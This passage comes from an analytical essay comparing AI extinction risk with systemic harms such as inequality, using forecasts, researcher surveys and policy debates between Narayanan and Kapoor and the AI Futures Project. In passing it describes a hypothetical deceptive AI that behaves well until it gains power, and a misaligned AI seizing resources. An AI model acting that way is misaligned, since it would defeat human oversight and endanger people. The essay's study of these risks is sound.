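| 10% over a few decades | Human extinction from AI | Obviously high enough to make it a top priority for society |
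| 1% | A catastrophe with billions of lives at stake, even if not existential | Spending should rise by orders of magnitude, and governments should consider measures as extreme as stopping AI development |
| About 0.015% | "p(doom)", undefined | Roughly the level they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist |

The last figure comes from a parenthetical remark by Narayanan and Kapoor about Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had called herself techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They wrote that this was about a thousand times the level at which they would be comfortable using that label, which puts their level at about 0.015%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 25 times that level and the 2023 skeptics' median of 0.12% is eight times it, so neither median forecaster is a techno-optimist by this standard.

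"About a thousandfold" is imprecise, but if Narayanan and Kapoor would have accepted any factor from 300 to 3,000, the threshold would be between 0.005% and 0.05%, still below both medians. A bigger difficulty is that "techno-optimist" describes an outlook, which is only loosely connected to probability. Khan felt optimistic at a number that Narayanan and Kapoor consider alarming, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could fail to qualify as an optimist and still have good reason to work on inequality first.

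Both medians fall between 0.015% and 1%, a range in which the essay sets no threshold. The 1% in the table concerns a different event, so we compare expected deaths. A 0.38% chance of extinction has the same expected death toll as a 1% chance of killing 3.1 billion people, which certainly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "billions of lives on the line". A 0.12% chance of extinction corresponds to a 1% chance of killing about one billion. If Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the superforecasters' median and weighed deaths in this way, they would find it hard to avoid the drastic implications they describe.

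The median skeptic in 2023 gave a 1% chance that more than 60% of humanity, or nearly five billion people, would die. A reader who accepted both that forecast and the essay's 1% threshold would want a large expansion of work on AI risk. That view would be quite close to that of the anonymous skeptic who thought 1% and 25% called for the same response.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept neither forecast. They say that anyone who trusts the tournament's estimates should prefer the forecasting experts' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, because past research found that people trained in forecasting outperform specialists. (The 2025 check of the tournament's resolved questions found the two groups about equally accurate.) But Narayanan and Kapoor add that even the forecasters' numbers may be far too high, so we can't treat 0.38% as their own credence.

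Narayanan and Kapoor also write in the essay that they would support making the safe transition to artificial general intelligence a global priority if they agreed with a forecast on the site Metaculus, where more than 1,300 forecasters had collectively given a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They don't agree with it because the Metaculus question defines parity by performance on graduate exams, which they think has little bearing on real work. Their condition doesn't involve any probability of extinction, which suggests that their priorities depend at least as much on how capable they expect AI to become as on how likely they think it is to kill everyone. The 2023 skeptics differed from them in mostly expecting very powerful AI by 2100.

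Narayanan and Kapoor wrote all these lines in a warning against unfounded probability estimates, nine months before they published their ranking of systemic harms. It is fair to read the two together, since they haven't withdrawn either, but doing so gives only a rough idea of what they would do with an estimate they trusted and doesn't show that they have one.

### What surveys can add

A survey could answer this question by asking each respondent for a probability precise enough to distinguish 0.1% from 1%, asking them to rank extinction against systemic harms, and cross-tabulating the answers. Three surveys have each asked one group about both the size of the risk and its importance, though less precisely. The totals for two answers still set a minimum for how many people gave both. For example, if 60% of people agree with one statement and 70% with another, at least 30% must agree with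 both.

| Survey | Lower-risk group | Priority statement | Minimum share of the lower-risk group that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Gave under 5% to extremely bad outcomes (42%) | Society should prioritize AI safety research more (70%) | 29% |
| Field, 2025 | Called catastrophic risks overstated (43%) | Technical researchers should be concerned about them (77%) | 47% |
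| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | Gave under 40% (43%) | AI extinction risk should be a global priority (93%) | 84% |

These are minimums, and the true shares could be as high as 100%. They depend on each survey's percentages describing the same respondents, which is only approximately true of the first two surveys.

The largest of the three is the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. About 42% gave less than 5%, and at least 29% of those must have wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did. This is decent evidence that people who give relatively low probabilities aren't always indifferent to the risk, but a researcher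 who gives 4% is still far above the superforecasters. Respondents could also want more safety research without worrying about extinction, because the survey's definition included making AI systems easier to interpret and research on policies to spread AI's benefits. The scale ran from "much less" to "much more", so those who chose the midpoint may have wanted no change because they thought the subject was important already.

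Grace and colleagues also asked about 11 worrying scenarios over the next 30 years. Misinformation came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Authoritarian control of populations and dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses each got 73%, and worsening inequality got 71%. Respondents rated each scenario separately and could mark all 11 as extreme concerns, so the list doesn't establish that they would put systemic harms first. Grace and colleagues also point out that the ratings don't distinguish between scenarios that people consider especially likely and those they consider especially disastrous.

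One pair of answers comes closer to separating how big a problem is from how much good another dollar spent on it would do. After reading a short argument about why advanced AI may do what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, so neither answer alone is a good measure of the priority they gave it.

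Grace and colleagues do break down the extinction estimates by characteristics such as region, type of employer and how much thought respondents had given to the subject. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little. Time spent thinking might serve as a crude measure of personal priority, and here more thought goes with a higher probability. But thinking about the subject could lead people to raise their estimates, or people who are already worried could think about it more.

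Field reports how far researchers and engineers agreed with various statements, but gives no numerical probabilities for them. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, the average answers for each profession were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

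On average, academics and industry professionals leaned toward agreeing with both statements. But the industry group had only about 18 people, and we can't tell from averages how many individuals agreed with both. "Concerned" also describes a professional duty, so we can't infer from it where respondents think public money should go.

A few of Field's respondents came closer to ranking the harms. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI destroying humanity. Another thought people wrongly expected the risk to come from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms such as fake news and inequality. The first respondent sounds like the kind of skeptic the puzzle is about, but we have no probability to compare with the ranking. The second seems to think that structural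 harms could themselves add up to a catastrophe.

The Harvard survey asked the same people for both a probability and a priority. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people before and after a talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the audience was not a random sample. Before he spoke, the median attendee put the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40% to 60%, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. And 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

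Only about six of the 89 didn't agree, so at least 32 of the roughly 38 people who gave less than 40% must have agreed. This is weak evidence about skeptics, because someone who gives 30% isn't a skeptic, and the lowest answer on offer, "under 5%", didn't separate people who believed 0.1% from those who believed 4%. The statement also compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so agreeing with it doesn't show how someone ranks the risk against job losses or surveillance.

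The talk changed attendees' probabilities more visibly than their overall agreement that the risk should be a global priority. About a third gave a higher probability afterwards, and the median rose to between 60% and 80%. Agreement had little room to rise and went only from 93% to 96%, although the share who agreed strongly went from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares report that people who already knew a great deal about the subject changed their probabilities less than newcomers did.

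## What can those who rank the risk low reply?

Skeptics whose probability of extinction is above the cap can still defend their ranking by challenging the comparison. They can argue that the probabilities are too poorly founded to compare with anything, that the obvious ways of reducing the risk would backfire, or that extinction already gets more than its share of attention. They can also point out that many policies help with both problems. Only the first argument could eliminate the cap, while the others change what follows from it.

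### Numbers without a foundation

In their 2024 essay at AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a doubter of a probability in only three ways, and none works for AI extinction. One way is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters of AI extinction have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

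Another way is to calculate from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this method for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts too rare for anyone to have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a good estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the AI.

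The only remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and point out that even the middle halves of the XPT's two groups, taken together, contain estimates that differ by a factor of at least 100. They also found no reassurance in the participants' written reasons, in which some forecasters imagined an AI accidentally wiping out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

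A single person's estimates can be just as far apart. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, one reader split an AI takeover into five steps. The reader assigned 95% to someone building human-level AI, 65% to powerful agents arriving before alignment becomes easy, 20% to alignment failing, 50% to a misaligned AI being able to take over, and 15% to no friendly AI stopping it. Multiplied together, these give about 0.9%. The reader then lowered the estimate to around 1 in 10,000, because the prediction resembled those of doomsday cults and because detailed predictions about the distant future usually fail. Neither reason determines how large the reduction should be, yet it moves the estimate from well above the 0.25% cap to well below it.

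Narayanan and Kapoor object to using probabilities of AI extinction in public policy. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation deciding between AI safety and labor rights therefore can't rely on their argument alone.

Defenders of forecasting point out that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that describes likelihood but that readers will interpret differently. Numbers also help people find out why they disagree. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at 10% can each say how much their estimate would change if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. Changes in a forecast can also be informative. On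 Metaculus, the collective probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, less than two weeks before the invasion.

This is a good argument for forecasting AI extinction, but it gives little support to comparing those forecasts with a cap. That comparison depends on how high the forecasts are, and forecasters can respond sensibly to news while their estimates stay ten times too high. Forecasters of the invasion also soon learned whether they were right.

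### Speculative risks

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish speculative risks, like catastrophic misalignment, from risks like nuclear war. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty comes from how unpredictable events are, and further study won't remove much of it. They call misalignment speculative because research might show that the true risk is zero.

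The "paperclip maximizer" is an imaginary AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the resources humanity needs to survive. Somebody would first have to put it in charge of something important, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail long before then. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive AI could behave well until it had enough power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. Researchers can study whether these assumptions hold for real systems.

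*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argues that nuclear war fails the same test. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Forecasters could start from the single nuclear conflict of the past 80 years, but none would keep to that base rate if Vladimir Putin announced an attack on television. Somebody who knew the future would give either nuclear war or AI extinction a probability of 0% or 100%. The AI Futures Project grants that AI is the harder case, but considers the difference one of degree.

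It also points out that the systemic harms fail the test, since nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust, or even knows whether the effect will be good or bad. This is the more damaging objection, because loss of trust is one of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor put first. They can partly answer it. Their essay reports that copywriters and translators have already lost a substantial number of jobs, and the Industrial Revolution is a reasonable precedent for upheaval at work, even though it's useless for predicting superintelligence. So they can give a better-founded probability for job losses than for extinction. But they can't do the same for every harm on their list, and a smaller harm doesn't automatically deserve priority over a much larger one because its probability is better founded.

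The AI Futures Project also complains that people who are very uncertain about a danger often end up acting as if they were certain of safety. It cites a column of 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of Covid and expected a pandemic, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The base-raters were wrong, but Covid is a convenient example for its argument, as the AI Futures Project partly concedes by mentioning the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. It also admits that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell policymakers to neglect speculative risks, and that it is interpreting them this way itself.

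The complaint is still correct about expected loss. If there is a 98% chance that the true risk is zero and a 2% chance that it is 5%, the overall probability is 0.1% until somebody finds out which case is real. Calling the risk speculative doesn't reduce this figure, but the uncertainty is a reason to fund research early, provided that the research will settle the question before the danger arrives. Astronomers had seven years to do this for the asteroid YR4.

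### Rankings without a number

Another reader at AI Snake Oil argued that refusing to estimate doesn't help, because "any choice of how to prioritize those will reflect a decision about likelihood". This is right for someone who compares harms by expected loss, since putting the systemic harm first commits them to a probability of extinction below the cap, even if they never state one.

Giving extinction risk a low priority doesn't always imply a cap on its probability. A person could have a rule that harms already under way come before harms that may never happen, and their ranking would then stay the same at any probability short of certainty. But this rule would put a mild present harm ahead of a 50% chance of extinction, which few people would accept. Narayanan and Kapoor evidently don't follow it, because they say a 10% risk would make extinction a top priority. Their ranking therefore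 implies a cap somewhere below 10%, even if they can't say where.

A skeptic could also honestly say that no single number describes what they think. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it by a range of probabilities. Someone's range might run from 0.01% to 1%, like the two estimates of the reader who split a takeover into five steps. With the 0.25% cap, the systemic harm is the bigger problem at the bottom of that range, and extinction is the bigger problem at the top.

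Whether the person can rank the systemic harm first depends on how they turn a range into a ranking. On a strict rule, one harm outranks another only if it does so at every probability in the range. The person then can't rank the systemic harm first, because the top of their range, 1%, is above the cap. They can't rank extinction first either, because it doesn't outrank the systemic harm at 0.01%. On a permissive rule, people may act on any probability in their range. Only the bottom of the range then has to meet the cap, so the person may put the systemic harm first. But they can't call someone with the same range mistaken for putting extinction first.

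A claim that systemic harms are "far more important" has to meet the strict rule, because it is meant to persuade people who would choose differently. Under that rule, uncertainty makes the ranking harder to defend. The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ran from nearly zero to about 1%, which crosses the 0.25% cap, so anyone who takes that whole range seriously has no firm ranking. The cap is also uncertain, and for someone unsure whether to count ten centuries of future people, the ranking holds only if the top of their range is below 0.011%.

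### Uncertainty without probability

Some risk analysts think that even ranges of probabilities are the wrong tool. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes judging separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, and treating whatever remains as ignorance.

Lohn explains this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which he calls the Belief. All three hidden sides might have stars too, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star. Once you have seen every side, all three figures are the same.

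Lohn agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability hides this. He shows that the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could have agreed about the evidence for catastrophe even though their initial median estimates differed by a factor of 250.

| Lohn's hypothetical figures | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
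|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophe (Belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Plausibility (Belief plus ignorance) | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |

The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence, so it doesn't reflect how much someone doesn't know. With these figures, the two sides would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for such figures, and Lohn thinks it more likely that the two sides also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, since the concerned side cited cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones.

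A skeptic may welcome a Belief of 0.05%, a fifth of the 0.25% cap, but the Plausibility is 200 times the cap. To be sure that extinction ranks lower, a skeptic needs a Plausibility below 0.25%, which requires the evidence against catastrophe to be more than 99.75% of the total. Ignorance doesn't count as evidence against catastrophe. If a forecaster's probability is the superforecasters' 0.38% and just 1% of the total is ignorance, the Plausibility is already about 1.4%, above all four caps. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so motivate more aggressive policy.

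Lohn acknowledges that the method has serious limits. When experts contradict each other, Belief and Plausibility may no longer be a lower and upper bound on the probability. The result also depends heavily on how analysts fill in what the experts left out. For example, suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if analysts treat the remainder as ignorance, but 3% or 4.2%, depending on the formula, if they treat it as evidence against catastrophe. Experts would also still be guessing, and they would have to guess three quantities instead of one.

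The objection that the numbers are unreliable therefore removes the cap only for people who stop comparing harms by expected loss. Everyone else must still decide which part of a wide range of probabilities to compare with the cap, and admitting that they don't know the probability gives them no reason to choose the low end.

### Policies that people can reasonably reject

Narayanan and Kapoor have a further objection that would apply even if the forecasts were better. In their 2024 essay at AI as Normal Technology, they argue from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids the open release of AI models asks researchers and companies to give up something valuable, so it owes them an explanation they could accept, and a forecaster's hunch about 2100 isn't one.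 In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that nobody knows how to account for violations of this principle in a cost-benefit calculation. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its authority.

The AI Futures Project asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own priorities would pass this test. Rules to stop AI from entrenching bias also limit what companies may do, and reasonable people disagree about what counts as bias. A reader at AI Snake Oil objected on different grounds that if a spaceship full of giant aliens landed, people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public until someone understood them better, even though nobody could estimate the danger.

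The alien case suggests that evidence of a danger can justify restrictions even without a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and reply that there is no comparable evidence of danger from AI. But the principle concerns how a state may treat its citizens, so it gives them no reason to think extinction less important than inequality. A government could consider extinction the greatest danger it faces and still refuse, on this principle, to ban open models.

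The principle does not change the cap for ranking by size. It can raise the cap for the next dollar, because a government that rules out licenses and bans may have only less effective tools left against extinction. It can still fund research, which restricts nobody's freedom beyond the taxes that pay for it. If the AI Futures Project is right about rules on bias, the government also loses some of its tools against systemic harms, which pushes the cap back down.

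### Would restricting access help?

A skeptic can concede that the risk is large and still deny that restricting AI would reduce it. Nonproliferation restrictions include export controls on hardware, licenses to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on releasing model weights, the files needed to run a model. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such limits can be enforced, because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They argue that governments would need ever harsher measures and that criminals would ignore the licenses.

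Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the limits to create new dangers. If a few models run everything, a flaw in one affects everything that relies on it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. A government that relies on keeping models scarce has few other defenses if somebody steals a model's weights. Only the staff of a few companies would have the access that deep safety research requires. And developers who trust central control may give AI systems more autonomy and more access to private data so that the systems can make safety decisions themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think this increases the risk that the policy is supposed to reduce.

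Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute objects that nonproliferation relies on "a single chokepoint", whereas resilience spreads defenses across society. The essay says governments neglect resilience because improving it takes competent everyday policymaking, which the US federal government finds hard, and because politicians can more easily justify intervening in a few AI companies than in society at large. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a government that fails to invest in resilience may be forced into nonproliferation later, when it will be more burdensome and less effective. They evidently don't rule out nonproliferation in every circumstance.

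The AI Futures Project is surprised by the claim that governments could respond to a shock more easily if AI were spread beyond anyone's control. A state that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack could do so more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The AI Futures Project also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. It favors rules for those companies, which it expects to reach dangerous capabilities first, and treaties under which countries slow down together. These measures would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. Wide access to AI for defense doesn't help if the defenders' AI is misaligned too.

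The two sides are partly discussing different policies. A treaty that slows the largest developers wouldn't create the monoculture that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. The two sides disagree more directly about chip controls. Narayanan and Kapoor count these as nonproliferation, while the AI Futures Project can imagine the United States and China jointly keeping chips from rogue states.

A reader at AI Snake Oil noticed a tension in the skeptical position. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay that the risk is too uncertain to estimate, but also that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They can reply that they know more about software monocultures than about superintelligence. But predicting the net effect of restrictions on extinction risk still requires some view of how extinction would happen.

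Suppose they are right and a restriction would raise the risk by a tenth. If the risk was 0.1%, the restriction adds 0.01 percentage points, or 820,000 expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive. If the risk was 5%, it adds half a percentage point, or 41 million expected deaths. The policy does more harm when the risk is larger, so its bad effects only affect tractability and can't be evidence that extinction matters less. No probability of extinction would justify funding this policy as protection, but the cap for ranking by size stays the same.

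One bad policy doesn't make the whole problem intractable either. The value of the next dollar depends on the best option available. One option is resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend as the main approach to catastrophic risks, so they must think it removes some of them. If resilience works well, a skeptic can't also claim that money does little against extinction.

### Measures that serve both ends

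In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four categories. They call the first three "no regret" policies because these should help however AI turns out.

| Category | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labor markets, the foundations of democracy | Still helpful |
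| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, AI literacy | Still helpful |
| Defenses and warnings | Early warning systems, AI for defenders, reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Still helpful |
| Spreading AI and its oversight more widely | Competition, open model releases, AI widely available for defense, several regulators instead of one | Might make the AI harder to control |

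The AI Futures Project supports many of the same policies as Narayanan and Kapoor, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation. It describes them as perhaps 75% allies and 25% opponents. A legislator doesn't need to know whether the chance of extinction is 0.01% or 10% to decide on the shared policies, so the cap implied by skeptics' priorities is irrelevant there.

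It becomes relevant again when a measure helps with one problem and worsens the other. Suppose a restriction removes a share $r$ of the extinction risk but increases the systemic harm by a share $h$. By expected loss, it does more good than harm if

$$r \, p \, L_X > h \, q \, L_S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{h}{r} \times \frac{q \, L_S}{L_X}$$

The last fraction is the cap from before, used here as the threshold for accepting the restriction. With the 0.25% cap, a restriction that cuts the extinction risk by 10% and worsens the systemic harm by 10% is worthwhile at any probability of extinction above 0.25%. It would be worthwhile at the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but not at the 2023 skeptics' median of 0.12%. If it worsened the systemic harm by only 2%, the threshold would be 0.05%, and it would be worthwhile at both medians. If it cut the extinction risk by only 2% while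 worsening the systemic harm by 10%, the threshold would be 1.25%, and it would be worthwhile at neither.

Conversely, the policies in Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth category reduce systemic harms but may increase the risk from a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. This advice is hard to reconcile with their preference for robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. By their own account, open release might fail that test, and a published model can't be recalled if the assumptions prove wrong. The 2024 essay is similarly one-sided in asking that policies be helpful even if the risk is negligible, and a commenter at AI Snake Oil objected that they should also be helpful if the risk is high.

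Harmless policies can also conflict, because they compete for money and legislators' time. Whistleblower protections and support for local newspapers are both "no regret", but a government that can afford only one must weigh how much each would help with which problem. The reply makes the cap irrelevant for cheap measures that most people would adopt anyway, such as incident reporting, but not for a large research budget, which still has to be divided.

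Some people reject the shared list as far too weak. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a January 2026 essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, calls resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and demands an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Its author thinks that extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not. "Meaningless" is too strong even so. If the chance of extinction were 60%, work on resilience would still have 40% of the value it would have if survival were certain, and more if it also made survival more likely. But someone with that estimate would be right to say that a list of policies everyone can agree on leaves most of the danger in place, and skeptics can't answer that objection by repeating that the list helps both sides.

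### Where the effort goes now

Skeptics can also argue that extinction has had enough attention, so new funding should go elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that AI safety research concentrates on what harm AI systems might be able to do, while hardly anyone studies how attackers actually use AI. They propose more funding for questions that matter if AI is normal technology, and they consider compromise on research funding healthy.

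The AI Futures Project calls their description of safety research false and astonishing. It claims that at major AI conferences, papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least 10 to 1. If so, the compromise would give more resources to the side that already has most of them.

The AI Futures Project gives no source for the 10 to 1 ratio, which may not be the right kind of measure. Elsewhere in the same article, it says it dislikes counting papers as evidence of scientific progress because such counts are "too easy to game". It does give a source for a second claim, that Microsoft alone employs more researchers on bias, privacy and fairness than all the world's companies employ on alignment. Microsoft reported more than 400 such people in 2024. For alignment, the AI Futures Project starts from an estimate of 300 researchers worldwide in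 late 2022. It assumes that the number grew to 500 by 2025, as projected, and that a quarter of them still worked at companies, which makes 125.

That is a ratio of a little over 3 to 1. It leaves out fairness researchers at every company except Microsoft, so the ratio across all companies could well be higher. But it could also be lower, because the figure of 125 alignment researchers comes from a projection, and the AI Futures Project's own cross-check allows up to twice as many. OpenAI's former Superalignment team had 25 members, and if they were between 10% and 20% of all alignment researchers at companies, the total was between 125 and 250. The 10 to 1 ratio might be correct, but the staff figures don't confirm it.

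The two sides may also be counting different bodies of research. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about "AI safety research", a label that many fairness researchers don't use for their work. AI safety research in this narrower sense could concentrate on catastrophic capabilities and still be a much smaller field than research on bias. The AI Futures Project anticipates this argument and replies that defining the field so narrowly would make the claim true by definition.

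If effort is uneven in this way, the reply weakens the case of those who make it. If every doubling of effort removes the same share of either problem, as assumed before, and ten times as much effort already goes to the systemic harm, another dollar removes ten times as large a share of the extinction risk as of the systemic harm. The cap for the next dollar is then a tenth of the cap by size.

| Cap by size | If effort is 3.2 to 1 | If effort is 10 to 1 |
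|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (ten-year harm, immediate extinction) | 0.08% | 0.025% |
| 1% (lifelong harm, immediate extinction) | 0.31% | 0.1% |

With the ten-year harm, the 2023 skeptics' 0.12% is above the new cap and LeCun's reported figure of under 0.01% is below it, whichever ratio is right. With the lifelong harm, the ratio determines whether the 2023 skeptics' figure is above the cap, because 0.12% is below 0.31% but above 0.1%.

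Counts of papers and staff are a poor measure of the total effort on each problem. Bias is only one of the 11 systemic harms on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, and a thousand papers on fair lending algorithms do little about mass surveillance or the decline of the free press. A funder who cares most about concentrated power may find that problem neglected too. Companies, meanwhile, have commercial reasons to make AI systems do as they are told, so some of their spending on ordinary product development may also reduce the risk of misalignment. One commenter at AI Snake Oil took this to mean that safety can't be separated from the rest of AI development. Another replied that a factory farmer has a financial reason to keep cows alive but not to treat them well.

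Legislation, like research, seems to focus more on other AI risks than on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite 700 AI-related bills introduced in US states in 2024, dozens of which passed. The AI Futures Project suspects that this counts any bill containing the word "AI", such as an education budget that includes a little money for teaching people about AI. It says that the vast majority of the bills concern issues such as bias, privacy and child pornography, and that none of those enacted when it wrote, soon after the Grok incident of July 2025, dealt with catastrophic misalignment. This gives a funder who wants to influence legislation a reason to expect the next dollar to achieve more if spent on extinction risk, unless lawmakers had passed nothing on it because no workable bill existed.
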